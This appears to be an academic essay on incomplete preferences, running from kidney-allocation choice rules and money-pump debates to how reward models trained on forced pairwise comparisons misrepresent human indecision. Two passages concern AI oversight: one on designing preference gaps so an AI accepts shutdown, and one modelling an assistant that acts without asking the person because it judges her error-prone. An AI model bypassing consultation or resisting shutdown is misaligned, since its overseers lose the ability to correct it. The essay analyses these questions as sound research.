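With additive functions, the two answers mean that age is worth more points than drinking, and drinking more than health. The only pair left undecided is YFC and ORH. If age, drinking and health are worth 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 points, YFC leads by 0.6 to 0.4. If they are worth 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, ORH leads by 0.6 to 0.4. Each patient is therefore possibly preferred to the other, and neither is necessarily preferred.

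*Deck of Cards method for Hierarchical, Robust and Stochastic Ordinal Regression* (2024) finds these relations by linear programming, which maximizes a sum subject to constraints. To check whether YFC is necessarily preferred to OFH, for example, a program maximizes OFH's advantage, *h* − *a*, over all points that fit the answers. Since *a* > *d* > *h*, this advantage is always negative, so YFC is necessarily preferred.

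If no compatible function exists, either the person has contradicted herself or the assumed form of the function doesn't fit her preferences. For example, if a respondent's choice between a younger patient and one who rarely drinks depends on the patients' health in other respects, no set of points fits her answers, even though they are consistent. Before asking her to correct an answer, the program should check whether her answers form a cycle, without assuming that her preferences can be represented by adding points.

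Sometimes a program needs a single function anyway. *PREF-XAI* (2026), which ranks explanations of a model's output by a user's preferences, warns that an arbitrarily chosen compatible set of weights may misrepresent the user. It tries the weights that satisfy the user's answers by the widest margin, and the average of 10,000 sampled sets. Another version keeps every explanation that ranks first under at least one sampled set, without choosing among them.

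Samples can also show how often one option beats another, but that share depends on what the program samples. An example is the probability that YFC beats ORH for the kidney respondent before she answers any further questions, which is the probability that youth outweighs rare drinking and good health combined.

| Treated as equally likely | Share in which YFC beats ORH |
|---|---|
| all 48 rankings | 1 in 12 |
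| the 12 additive rankings | 1 in 6 |
| all ways of dividing a fixed total of points among the three attributes | 1 in 4 |

All three calculations use the same three statements, and the respondent has said nothing that favours one calculation over another. The same problem arises in *Bayesian Deck-of-cards-based Ordinal Regression with Sequential Preference Elicitation* (2026), which ranks Italian regions on several criteria. Emilia Romagna had a 56.5% probability of ranking above Trento when the value of each criterion had to follow a straight line, but Trento had a 63.6% probability of ranking above Emilia Romagna when the lines could bend.

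## Choosing while comparisons stay open

Suppose a kidney becomes available before the respondent has settled her open comparisons. Four patients are waiting, three of them with the familiar profiles YFH, YFC and ORH. The fourth, M, is a compromise, a 55-year-old who had four drinks a day and is otherwise healthy. All else equal, she favours younger patients at every level of drinking and lighter drinkers at every age, but her statements still settle only one of the six comparisons between these patients, YFH over YFC.

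### Four rules for one waiting list

| Rule | Who can get the kidney |
|---|---|
| Choose any patient whom no other patient beats | YFH, ORH or M |
| Choose any patient who comes first in some completion | YFH, ORH or M, but not M if points are proportional |
| Keep to the current plan unless another patient beats it | depends on the plan |
| Choose only a patient at least as good as all the others | nobody yet |

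The first rule, usually called maximality, excludes only YFC. The second is a simple form of prospectism, which the philosopher Caspar Hare proposed in 2010. *Ensemble Prospectism* (Kaivanto, 2016) restates prospectism for choices without risk. If every completion is allowed, the two rules select the same options from any finite list, because Szpilrajn's method can put any unbeaten option at the top.

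They differ when the program considers only some completions. Suppose a patient loses a fixed number of points for each year of age and a fixed number for each daily drink. A patient halfway between YFH and ORH would be 50 years old and have about two and a half drinks a day, and M is worse than that on both attributes. M therefore scores less than the average of YFH and ORH, so at least one of them always scores more than M. Which one it is depends on the points, so neither beats M for every choice of points.

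The third rule can give different results for the same patients and preferences. If the exchange has provisionally promised the kidney to YFC, it switches to YFH, but if it has promised the kidney to ORH or M, it doesn't switch. Gerasimou used the fourth rule to interpret people who put off a choice. It works when waiting does little harm, but a donated kidney soon becomes unusable. Wasting it is also an outcome, presumably the one the respondent ranks last, so an exchange that defers needs another rule for when time runs out.

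Kaivanto proposes breaking ties by choosing the option that comes first in the most completions. If only YFH, YFC and ORH are waiting, there are three completions without ties, and YFH comes first in two of them. Kaivanto argues that choosing YFH therefore gives better than even odds of picking the option that turns out to be better. But as before, there is no reason to assume the completions are equally likely, and the result depends on who else is waiting, even if that patient has no chance of getting the kidney. If ORC replaces YFC, ORH comes first in two of the three completions. Across all 48 rankings of the eight profiles, YFH ranks above ORH in 24 and below it in the other 24.

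### A loss made of permitted choices

The first two rules can also go wrong over several choices. The respondent prefers YFH (A⁺) to YFC (A) and does not rank ORH (B) against either. Suppose the exchange has assigned the kidney to A⁺.

1. It may reassign the kidney to B, because she doesn't rank A⁺ against B.
2. It may then reassign the kidney to A, because she doesn't rank B against A.

The kidney goes to A, although it could have gone to A⁺. Kaivanto describes a version by the philosopher Martin Peterson in which the person then pays a little to swap A for A⁺ and is back where she started with less money. Peterson concluded that prospectism can't be a theory of rational choice, because it permits a sequence of choices that she knows in advance will lose money.

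This can happen without a swindler. Suppose one kidney must go to YFH or ORH this week, and another to YFC or a second ORH patient next week. If the exchange tosses a coin each time, there is a one in four chance that it picks ORH and then YFC. As long as the respondent doesn't care which week each patient is treated, she would prefer YFH and then ORH, because one kidney still goes to an ORH patient and the other goes to YFH instead of YFC.

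In the money pump against cyclic preferences, the person's preferences force her to pay. Here they only permit the loss, since she can refuse either trade. Gustafsson thinks the mistake is making the first trade, which could leave her with something worse than A⁺ and can't get her anything she prefers to it. A cautious person would therefore keep A⁺. But in *Money-Pump Arguments* he uses this caution to build a pump that does force a loss.

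A⁻ means A after a small payment, A⁻⁻ means A after a larger one, and B⁻ means B after a small payment. The agent prefers to pay less, but she ranks none of the A options against any of the B options. She starts with A and gets up to four offers, which stop as soon as she accepts one. She reasons backwards from the last offer.

| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses | Cautious choice |
|---|---|---|---|
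| 4 | B⁻ | A | either |
| 3 | B | A or B⁻ | accept, because refusing risks B⁻ and can't bring anything she prefers to B |
| 2 | A⁻⁻ | B | either |
| 1 | A⁻ | A⁻⁻ or B | accept, because refusing risks A⁻⁻ and can't bring anything she prefers to A⁻ |

She accepts the first offer and pays for A⁻, although she could have kept A for free by refusing all four.

The argument shares most of its premises with the one against cycles. It adds five:

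- Every gap between two options survives some small worsening of at least one of them.
- If a gap survives a small worsening of one option, it also survives some small worsening of the other.
- It is irrational to turn down an option and then choose a slightly worse version of it, if the person knew from the start which choices were coming.
- If a series of choices is irrational and the person's beliefs and preferences are not, at least one of the choices is irrational.
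- Whether a choice is rational doesn't depend on what the person will in fact choose later.

The last three support the caution. Trading A⁺ for B and then B for A is irrational, so at least one of the two trades must be irrational. If only the remaining options matter, the second trade isn't, because she doesn't rank B against A. So the first trade is irrational, even if she would have stopped at B.

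Someone who trusts herself to stop at B will find this conclusion hard to accept. In the longer pump, she could also refuse every offer. Gustafsson replies that once A⁺ is gone it is a sunk cost, and only her preference between B and A should guide her. But she has no preference between them, so she can base her choice on what she gave up earlier without acting against any preference. So her position is stronger than that of someone with cyclic preferences, who can avoid the loss only by turning down an option she prefers. Thornley (2023) argues more generally in *There are no coherence theorems* that the conclusions of money-pump arguments aren't theorems, because they rest on substantive assumptions that may be false.

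Even if the argument succeeds, it applies to fewer gaps than it seems to. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson treats a preference as a disposition to rank two options if one were to compare them, so a person can have a preference without having made the comparison. A respondent whom nobody has asked about YFH and ORH, but who would rank them if asked, has complete preferences in this sense. The argument applies only to someone who would still find no ranking after comparing them.

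### Filling the gaps by contract

An agent (any person or program that makes choices) can avoid trading down by refusing to trade between options it hasn't ranked against each other. Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, described such an agent, which keeps the pizza it has unless it prefers the one on offer. He saw nothing wrong with this behaviour but later changed his mind. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that this kind of agent misses improvements it could have had.

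In one example, John and David share a pizza and get several chances to swap it for another, chosen at random. They accept a swap only if both prefer the new pizza.

| Topping | Value to John | Value to David |
|---|---|---|
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but as a pair they don't rank anchovy against either topping. John vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes one from anchovy to pepperoni. They can therefore get stuck with mushroom, even though swapping to anchovy and then to pepperoni would have given them a topping they both prefer.

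Wentworth and Lorell suggest a contract in which John and David each give up one veto. Both must expect to gain from it. Suppose they expect 10 chances to swap mushroom for anchovy and 30 to swap anchovy for pepperoni. If they took all of them, David would gain 2 points ten times and lose 1 point thirty times, so he wouldn't sign. But if the contract allows the second swap only a third of the time, at random, they expect ten swaps of each kind. On average, they then have anchovy as often as before, ten mushroom pizzas become pepperoni, and John and David each gain 10 points.

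The same method works whenever an agent prefers one option to another but doesn't rank a third against either, as with A⁺, A and B. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that agents with these gaps have a reason to fill them, and will keep doing so until a single utility function describes their choices.

One weakness they mention is that John and David look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. This is odd for two people, but less so for a program whose designer or training process sets its preferences in advance. Another is that the two need similar beliefs about which offers will come, or they may not agree on the probabilities.

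Thornley's main objection is that the veto, rather than the gap, causes the loss. An agent that looks ahead can accept anchovy in order to swap it for pepperoni, without ranking anchovy against anything. An agent that doesn't look ahead won't notice what it missed, so the loss gives it no reason to change its preferences. Filling a gap doesn't always help either. Suppose an agent must choose A or B, and either choosing B would lead to A⁺ or choosing A would lead to B⁺, an improved B, with equal probability. If the agent chooses A with probability *p*, it misses an improvement with probability 0.5*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*), which equals one half for any *p*.

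### Rules that look at earlier and later options

Thornley suggests that an agent should never choose an option worse than one it has turned down. After trading A⁺ for B, it would refuse to trade B for A. To cover later options too, he adds that it should avoid any series of trades if another available series ends with something it prefers. It may pick any of the remaining series.

Wentworth replied that a real agent seldom knows which trades it will be offered. Thornley answered by treating an uncertain future as a lottery. Suppose that after trading A for B, the agent has a 50% chance of being offered A⁺, which it would accept with probability *p*. The first trade then amounts to a lottery that gives A⁺ with probability 0.5*p* and B otherwise. If the agent doesn't rank this lottery against A, it can choose either without a sure loss.

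In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) turned this idea into a general rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, and proved that it works. A plan specifies what the agent will do at every point it might reach. The agent may follow a plan if no plan available now or earlier beats it. In the longer pump, A⁻, A⁻⁻ and B⁻ are all worse than something the agent could have had for free, so the agent may choose only A or B. It has no reason to pay for protection against A⁻⁻, which it would never choose.

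An agent that follows this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. The proofs assume that the agent's preferences contain no cycle with a strict step and don't change over time. They also assume that the agent knows which choices could arise and has definite probabilities for anything uncertain. The other conditions depend on how the agent plans.

| Type of planning | What the agent does | When the result holds |
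|---|---|---|
| Naive | picks an acceptable plan at each step, without asking whether it will stick to it | when nothing is uncertain, or when no event's probability depends on what the agent plans to do afterwards |
| Sophisticated | predicts its own later choices and considers only plans it would carry out | with or without uncertainty |
| Resolute | picks a plan at the start and sticks to it | with or without uncertainty, by definition |

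Petersen shows that without the condition about earlier plans, sophisticated agents can still end up with a worse result than they could have had.

This answers the claim that gaps always lead to losses. It doesn't refute Gustafsson, who would reject the rule because it lets an option that is no longer available affect a choice. The two sides disagree about whether such an option should matter, not about the mathematics.

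### Whether the gaps survive

The dispute arose partly because Thornley had proposed building AI systems with gaps in their preferences so that they would accept being shut down. Avoiding losses isn't enough for that purpose if the agent ends up acting as though its preferences were complete.

In a comment on Petersen's article, Wentworth objected that an agent following the rule picks a plan at the start and from then on acts as if it had complete preferences favouring that plan. Nobody can say beforehand which complete preferences these will be, but Wentworth didn't think that mattered, because what counts is the agent's behaviour.

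The objection has some mathematical support. Suppose John and David can plan for every possible series of offers and randomize among their plans. If no other plan is better for one of them and at least as good for the other, the plan they choose maximizes some weighted sum of their two utilities. Someone who watched them carry it out could describe them as maximizing a single utility function.

Petersen replies that the plan an agent follows doesn't show which other plans it would have accepted. A hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare hay with water may set off towards the hay. We can then predict where it will end up, but it might just as easily have gone to the water.

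Choices from different menus can also reveal the gap, as in Eliaz and Ok's method. An agent that may choose either A⁺ or B may still choose A⁺ when B⁺ is added to the menu, which a tie between A⁺ and B would rule out. A single run through one series of choices may not reveal the gap, even though it exists. Whether that is a problem depends on the gap's purpose.

Some gaps close when the agent faces choices it hadn't foreseen. Suppose it turns down A⁺ for B, expecting no further choices, and then unexpectedly gets the chance to swap B for A. The rule now forbids A, so the agent has to keep B, although it doesn't rank the two. Petersen proves that this can't happen if the unforeseen choices introduce no new options. If they do, the number of gaps that can close is limited, provided that the options divide into groups in which each option is comparable with every other option in its group and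 with none outside it. The gaps between the best options in different groups then never close.

The kidney profiles don't meet this condition. YRH is comparable with all the others, so all the profiles would have to be in one group, but that group would contain nine open pairs. Petersen's limit therefore doesn't prevent the respondent's open comparisons from being closed. A program that applied the rule to her preferences would have to keep track of which patients it had turned down and check which open comparisons those decisions had closed.

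### Opaque sweetening

Gaps in a preference ordering cause another problem when the results of a choice depend on chance. Hare's example, called opaque sweetening, has two unranked options, A and B, and a slightly better version of each, A⁺ and B⁺. The chooser ranks neither A⁺ against B nor B⁺ against A. The kidney profiles fit this pattern if A is YFC, A⁺ is YFH, B is ORC and B⁺ is ORH. A fair coin decides who gets the kidney.

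| Lottery | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | YFC | ORC |
| Sweetened | ORH | YFH |

The sweetened lottery looks better because both lotteries give an even chance of a young heavy drinker or an old light drinker, but the patients in the sweetened one are otherwise healthy. On heads, the sweetened lottery gives the kidney to ORH and the plain one gives it to YFC. On tails, they give it to YFH and ORC respectively. Both pairs are open, so however the coin lands, the respondent won't prefer the sweetened lottery's patient to the plain lottery's.

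Hare's full version of prospectism, which covers lotteries, favours the sweetened lottery. It permits a lottery only if that lottery maximises expected utility under at least one utility function that completes the person's preferences. Every such function ranks YFH above YFC and ORH above ORC, so it also gives the sweetened lottery the higher expected utility.

Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, describe the conflict as one between two principles. Under Stochastic Dominance, she should prefer a lottery if, for each possible outcome, it gives at least as high a chance of something at least as good, and for some outcome a higher chance. This favors the sweetened lottery. Under Statewise Maximality, she may lack a preference for a lottery if she can be sure that she won't prefer its result to the other lottery's, so she may choose the plain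 one.

The main argument for Statewise Maximality is that she already knows what she would think with full information. She would have no preference once she saw the coin, so she should have none now. Francis and Gustafsson reply that people shouldn't always adopt attitudes they know they will have later. Suppose one lottery gives A⁺ on heads and A on tails, and another gives A on heads and A⁺ on tails. Before the toss, she should be indifferent between them, even though she knows she will prefer one once she sees the coin.

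They also give a positive argument for the sweetened lottery. It assumes that preferences are transitive and that, when comparing two lotteries, she can ignore any state in which they have the same result (the Sure-Thing Principle). It also assumes that if one patient is at least as good as another on every attribute, she doesn't care which of them gets the kidney on heads and which on tails. YFC and ORC are both at least as good as OFC on every attribute. The argument uses three equally likely states.

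| Lottery | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | YFC | ORC | OFC |
| 2 | OFC | ORC | YFC |
| 3 | ORC | OFC | YFC |
| 4 | ORC | YFC | OFC |

Each lottery differs from the one before only by swapping OFC with one other patient, so she is indifferent between neighbouring lotteries and, by transitivity, between the first and the last. The first and last lotteries have the same result in state 3. Setting that state aside, they differ only in whether YFC or ORC comes first. So she is also indifferent to the order of YFC and ORC, even though she can't rank the two patients.

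She can therefore swap the prizes in the plain lottery, so that it gives ORC on heads and YFC on tails. The sweetened lottery gives ORH on heads and YFH on tails, which is better in both cases. By transitivity, she should prefer the sweetened lottery to the original plain one.

The assumption about swaps is the easiest to question, because it is a limited form of Stochastic Dominance. Francis and Gustafsson defend it by arguing that it involves only patients she can compare, and that rejecting it means giving up almost all reasoning from probabilities. Someone could instead reject the Sure-Thing Principle. But the sweetened lottery is the better choice for a program that has to pick between lotteries like these. It improves the other health of whoever gets the kidney, and the only objection to it depends on which side of the coin each patient is assigned to.

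### When a lottery beats a compromise

With proportional points, a coin toss between YFH and ORH is better than giving the kidney to M, the 55-year-old who had four drinks a day, because the recipient would on average be younger and have drunk less. But the respondent prefers neither YFH nor ORH to M. If she prefers the coin toss, she violates Negative Dominance, which allows a preference for one lottery over another only if some outcome of the first is better than some outcome of the second.

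Francis and Gustafsson reject the principle. They imagine a choice between a job with a salary of $160,000 and 35 days of holiday, and a gamble with an equal chance of a job with $100,000 and 55 days or one with $200,000 and 5 days. The gamble averages $150,000 and 30 days. Someone who values money and holidays in proportion to their amounts can reasonably prefer the first job to the gamble, even if she can't rank it against either of the other two jobs.

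*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that Negative Dominance conflicts with the independence condition behind expected-utility representations when preferences over a rich enough set of outcomes are incomplete. It keeps Negative Dominance and gives up independence. *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024) uses a related conflict to argue against incompleteness. It also acknowledges reasons to accept incompleteness, such as results showing that, under fairly weak assumptions, any ranking of infinite outcomes either is incomplete or has no finite description.

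An exchange that accepts Negative Dominance can give the kidney to M. One that keeps independence and uses proportional points should prefer a coin toss between YFH and ORH to giving the kidney to M, although the respondent would not choose either of them over M.

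## Training AI systems on comparisons that have no answer

A kidney exchange still has to choose when a respondent leaves a comparison open, but it can keep a record that she left it open. Developers of AI systems usually lose that information during training. They show people two outputs for the same prompt, ask which is better, and train a reward model to give each output a score that fits the answers. They then adjust the AI system to produce outputs with high scores. Because each output gets a single score, the scores form a complete ordering even if the people's preferences were incomplete.

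### From choices to scores

Reward models usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which Freedman and colleagues used to score patients, but with scores that correspond to the logarithms of theirs. If r(x) and r(y) are the scores of two outputs, the chance that a person chooses x over y is

1 / (1 + e^(r(y) − r(x))).

Two outputs with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and if output x leads by 2.2 points, it has a 90% chance. Training changes the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. With a lead of 2.2 points, the penalty is 0.11 if the person chose the output with the higher score and 2.3 if they chose the other.

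A reward model is normally a neural network, so it can score outputs that nobody has compared. People may have compared only one pair of outputs for a given prompt, but once the model has scored 1,000 outputs for that prompt, it has ranked or tied all 499,500 pairs.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues trace this practice to rational choice theory, which represents what a person wants by a single utility function. Direct preference optimization, a popular method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, makes the same assumption. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list CP-nets and utilities with several dimensions as alternatives that can represent incomplete preferences.

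The formula does allow for human inconsistency. Its general form multiplies the scores by a number β. People choose at random when β is zero and choose the better option more reliably as β grows. But β only changes how often they make mistakes. For every pair, the formula still assumes that one option is better or the two are equal.

### What a coin flip does to the scores

Suppose a developer is training an assistant to recommend patients to a kidney exchange. The respondent finds the young heavy drinker (YFH) and the old light drinker (ORH) incomparable, but she has to pick one, so she flips a coin. If she answers this question 100 times, she picks each patient about 50 times. The scores that make these choices most probable are equal, so the reward model treats the two patients as tied.

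She also compares YFH with YFH⁺, the young patient who had three drinks a day instead of five, and picks YFH⁺ 90% of the time. The reward model now gives YFH and ORH 0 points each and YFH⁺ 2.2. These scores predict that she would also pick YFH⁺ over ORH 90% of the time, though nobody has asked her to compare them. If she finds those two patients incomparable as well, she would flip a coin again, and the small improvement from YFH to YFH⁺ will have led the reward model to predict a preference she doesn't have.

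Asking her the third question doesn't correct the scores. If she answers 100 questions about each pair, ORH's best-fit score is halfway between the scores of the two young patients, 0.58 points from each.

| Pair | Respondent picks the first patient | Fitted scores predict |
|---|---|---|
| YFH⁺ and YFH | 90% | 76% |
| YFH⁺ and ORH | 50% | 64% |
| ORH and YFH | 50% | 64% |

The scores understate her only preference and imply two others that she doesn't have. More answers of the same kind would make the developer more confident in these scores, but no set of three scores can match all three rows. An assistant that always recommends the patient with the highest score would then choose YFH⁺ over ORH every time.

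A single recorded answer doesn't show whether it reflects a preference or an arbitrary choice. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, gives the example of a traveller who picks Lisbon over Barcelona. The traveller may prefer Lisbon, may have picked it arbitrarily, or may have started without a preference and formed one by thinking about it. All three produce the same entry in the data. Asking the same question repeatedly could reveal some arbitrary choices, but preference datasets typically compare any given pair of outputs only once, according to Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*.

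### Competing priorities

The damage depends on what people do when they can't decide, which isn't always to choose at random. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) studies this with a model in which a person has several weighted priorities. In any comparison, each priority adds points to the option it favours, and the model totals each option's points separately before comparing them. If the combined total is very small, the person is indifferent. If it is larger but one option's lead is small relative to it, she is conflicted. Otherwise she has a preference.

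For example, let the respondent's weights be 0.4 for age, 0.5 for drinking and 0.1 for other health. Suppose she is indifferent when the total is below 0.1 and conflicted when the lead is less than a quarter of the total. Two of the five daily drinks are worth 0.2 points.

| Pair | Points for the first | Points for the second | Lead needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YFH and ORH | 0.4 (age) | 0.5 (drinking) | 0.225 | conflict |
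| YFH⁺ and ORH | 0.4 (age) | 0.3 (drinking) | 0.175 | conflict |
| YFH⁺ and YFH | 0.2 (drinking) | 0 | 0.05 | prefers YFH⁺ |

A single score could not reproduce these answers. Flanigan and Si prove that their model reduces to Bradley-Terry when both thresholds are zero and a case's rating on each priority doesn't depend on the other cases. A tiny lead is then enough for a preference, and any remaining hesitation counts as random error.

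### What forced answers cost

To measure how much harm this assumption does, Flanigan and Si simulated people with five priorities. Each decision offered five candidates, described by five features with random values, and the person's true weights determined how much each feature mattered. They drew 40 sets of weights. For each set, a program chose informative pairs to ask about and estimated the weights, assuming the answers followed Bradley-Terry.

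When the simulated people had a preference, their answers followed the Bradley-Terry model. When they were conflicted or indifferent, they still had to choose. In one version they flipped a coin, in another they followed the most important priority that clearly favoured one side, and in a third they picked the candidate most like themselves.

The estimated weights were wrong by 14% to 24% of the largest possible error, depending on how people dealt with indecision. The error was negligible if the undecided answers also followed the Bradley-Terry model. When people decided by their most important priority, the estimates overstated its weight in 38 of the 40 runs, by an average of 13 percentage points across all runs. Favouring similar candidates usually moved the estimated weights towards the person's own features.

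The effect on actual decisions was mixed. The table shows how much value is lost when the estimated weights lead to the wrong choice of candidate. The average loss is given as a share of the typical gap between the best and worst candidates, and the worst-case loss as a share of the largest possible gap.

| What people do when undecided | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| flip a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
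| follow the most important decisive priority | 1.1% | 17% |
| pick the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

Average losses are small because weights in roughly the right proportions usually still rank the best candidate first, and mistakes are most likely when the leading candidates are nearly equal. The worst-case figures come from a search for the five candidates on which the estimated weights cause the largest loss. Randomly drawn candidates will rarely produce losses that large, but a system trained to find high-scoring outputs doesn't draw them at random and may be more likely to find the ones that the reward model overrates.

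### Letting people say they can't decide

Flanigan and Si also tested letting people report indecision. A report of conflict can be more informative than a choice. In the kidney example, if the respondent says she is conflicted between YFH and ORH, the lead is less than a quarter of the total, so neither age nor drinking can have more than five thirds of the other's weight. A forced answer in favour of ORH would suggest only that drinking probably matters more, by an unknown amount.

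In a simulation with fairly high thresholds (0.4 each), the reports made a large difference. The maximum possible weight error is 2.

| Data the program used | Weight error after 100 questions | Average loss after 25 questions |
|---|---|---|
| choices and reports of indecision | 0.014 | 0.03% |
| forced choices that follow Bradley-Terry exactly | 0.16 | 1.2% |
| choices only, with undecided answers discarded | 0.34 | 1.8% |

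When people could report indecision, the weight error fell below 0.05 after about 25 questions, which is few enough for a real survey. The second row is idealized because it assumes that people who can't decide produce exactly the kind of noise the program is designed to handle. Forced choices did better than reports only at the highest thresholds tested, when almost every answer was "I can't decide".

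Discarding the undecided answers gave the worst results in the table. These answers come from the pairs where the priorities nearly balance or hardly matter, not from a random sample of pairs, so leaving them out can bias the estimated weights no matter how many questions the person answers.

Giving people a single "I can't decide" option worked about as well as giving them separate options for conflict and indifference. This is useful because Wang doubts that ordinary respondents could reliably tell incomparability from indifference or uncertainty. But the result helps only with estimating weights, not with deciding what to do about a particular gap.

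The simulated people also reported their indecision accurately, apart from some random noise. Real people might say they are undecided to avoid a difficult question, as Flanigan and Si acknowledge. The program might also benefit less from reports of indecision if it couldn't choose which pairs to ask about. There is some evidence that people's indecision is real. Flanigan and Si examined interviews in which 20 people each talked through three kidney decisions, and found signs of indecision, such as arguing back and forth or expressing discomfort, in 18 of the 20 people.

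### What annotators can usually answer

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) says that the usual procedure for language models requires annotators to pick one of two outputs. Some developers collect other kinds of answers, but these don't normally leave the comparison open either.

| Answer | How training normally uses it | What happens to an incomparable pair |
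|---|---|---|
| Tie | as evidence that the scores are close | it looks like equality |
| Graded preference, from "negligibly better" to "significantly better" | as a larger or smaller gap between scores | it looks like a slight preference |
| Separate rating of each output | as a label for that output alone | the two outputs are never compared |
| Skip | not at all | it disappears |

Ties are worth collecting, since ignoring them also makes learning less accurate. But recording a tie between incomparable outputs introduces the same kind of error into the reward model as the coin flips did. A graded scale has a similar problem, because an annotator who finds two outputs incomparable still has to pick one as better. The mildest grade suggests that the outputs differ very little, when each may be much better than the other in some respects.

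Skipping is the most honest of these answers for someone who can't decide. However, *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers commonly discard skipped pairs, assuming the person was being irrational. Keeping the skips as answers would take little effort, but developers would then need a training method that can use them.

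### A formula with four answers

Drago and colleagues propose a method in which a person comparing two outputs can judge either one better, call them equal, or call them incomparable. The reward model gives each output several scores, one for each objective, such as speed and safety for a self-driving car. This is a multi-utility representation with noise added. The developer must choose the number of objectives in advance.

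Let δ₁, …, δ_d be the first output's leads on the d objectives, which are negative where it is behind. Let T be their sum and s their standard deviation, which measures how far apart the leads are. Each answer gets a strength:

- First is better: T/2
- Second is better: −T/2
- Equal: α
- Incomparable: γ√d·s + β

The probability of an answer is e raised to its strength, divided by the sum of the same quantity for all four answers. The constants α and β set how readily the person says "equal" or "incomparable", and γ sets how strongly she responds to conflict. With one objective there is no conflict, so s is zero. If we also rule out "incomparable", the formula becomes a 1970 extension of Bradley-Terry that allows ties. If we rule out ties as well, it becomes Bradley-Terry.

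The table shows the formula's results for the kidney patients when α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 0.5. The leads are on age and drinking.

| Pair | Leads | First better | Second better | Equal | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YFH and ORH | 12, −12 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| YFH⁺ and ORH | 12, −6 | 3% | 0% | 0% | 96% |
| YFH⁺ and YFH | 0, 6 | 64% | 0% | 9% | 27% |
| Two identical patients | 0, 0 | 17% | 17% | 48% | 17% |

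With several scores, the formula can represent an improvement to YFH without implying that it settles the comparison with ORH. But training is harder than in Bradley-Terry, where the penalty for any answer is a convex function of the difference in scores. A convex function has no local minimum above its lowest value, so training has no such point to get stuck at.

The penalty for "incomparable" breaks this pattern because it is not convex. It is almost zero when the leads are 12 and −12, or −12 and 12, because the formula makes this answer very likely there. Halfway between these points, both leads are zero and the penalty is 1.74. Drago and colleagues prove that at least one answer's penalty must be non-convex if there are at least two objectives and the formula meets some basic requirements. A large enough lead on every objective must make a preference the most likely answer, no difference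 must make "equal" the most likely, and large, equally sized leads in conflicting directions must make "incomparable" the most likely. This matters less for neural networks, whose training problems are not convex anyway, than for simple models in which Bradley-Terry would guarantee the best fit.

The formula has a more surprising fault when there are four or more objectives. In an all-else-equal comparison, where the first output is better on one objective and equal on the rest, a large enough improvement makes "incomparable" the most likely answer. If the improvement is x, "first is better" has strength x/2. To meet the requirements, γ must be greater than (d − 2)√d / (4√(d − 1)), so the strength of "incomparable" grows faster than (d − 2)x/4, which is at least x/2 with four or more objectives. With two or three objectives, a suitable γ avoids this fault.

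A developer also can't fully recover the individual objectives from the answers, although the total across all objectives is always recoverable. With two objectives, the developer can't tell which is which, and with three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives predict the same answers. The developer could therefore learn that two outputs are in conflict without knowing which values are responsible.

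Wang gives a reason not to treat every conflict between objectives as incomparability. Preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake are each better than the other in some respect, but nobody finds the choice hard. A program that called two options incomparable whenever neither dominated the other would get this case wrong. Drago and colleagues' formula can get it right, because it lets a huge advantage on one objective outweigh a tiny disadvantage on another if γ is small enough.

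### When indecision looks like error

Forcing people to choose can also affect an AI system's estimate of how reliable they are. Benavoli and colleagues consider a person who judges options by two values and, when she has to choose, combines them with slightly different weights each time. Suppose one option is better by a point on the first value and worse by a point on the second. She gives the first value 55% of the weight on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. She then chooses the first option whenever the first value's weight is above 50%, which happens 69% of the time. If one option is better on both values, she always chooses it.

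She chooses the other option 31% of the time, which a system that assumes she has a single utility function will treat as frequent mistakes. Benavoli and colleagues show that her answers look almost the same as those of someone with one utility function who makes random errors, except that the errors are more frequent when the values conflict.

They then ask what an assistant would do with this conclusion. The assistant tries to do what is best for the person. It can carry out its own proposal, do nothing, or ask her, and she can then allow the proposal or switch the assistant off. Suppose it is certain that its proposal is worth 10 to her and the current plan is worth 8. If it thinks she chooses correctly 90% of the time, asking her is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 8 = 9.8. Acting is worth 10, so it acts without asking. If it thought she never made mistakes, asking would also be worth 10.

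Forcing a rational person to choose can therefore make it look as if the assistant would do better not to consult her. If she can answer "incomparable" and the assistant compares options on each value separately, asking her is never worse than acting alone.

The argument depends heavily on how certain the assistant is. If it is unsure what the person wants, asking her can be worthwhile even if she sometimes makes mistakes, because her answer gives it information. But reward models usually produce one score without a measure of uncertainty. Benavoli and colleagues simulated 1,000 cases in which an assistant learned from 30 noisy comparisons. An assistant that used only its best estimate never asked the person, while assistants that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did. Adding an "incomparable" option wouldn't remove the person's genuine mistakes, so developers would still need the assistant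 to represent its uncertainty.

### Comparing systems one prompt at a time

Even if annotators could answer every question, their answers might not determine which system is best. Developers collect comparisons one prompt at a time but must choose a system that will answer every prompt. We can treat a system as an outcome with one attribute for each prompt. Preferring one answer to another then means preferring a system that gives the first answer to an otherwise identical system that gives the second. Whitfill and Slocum define preferences between answers this way, which makes them all-else-equal preferences.

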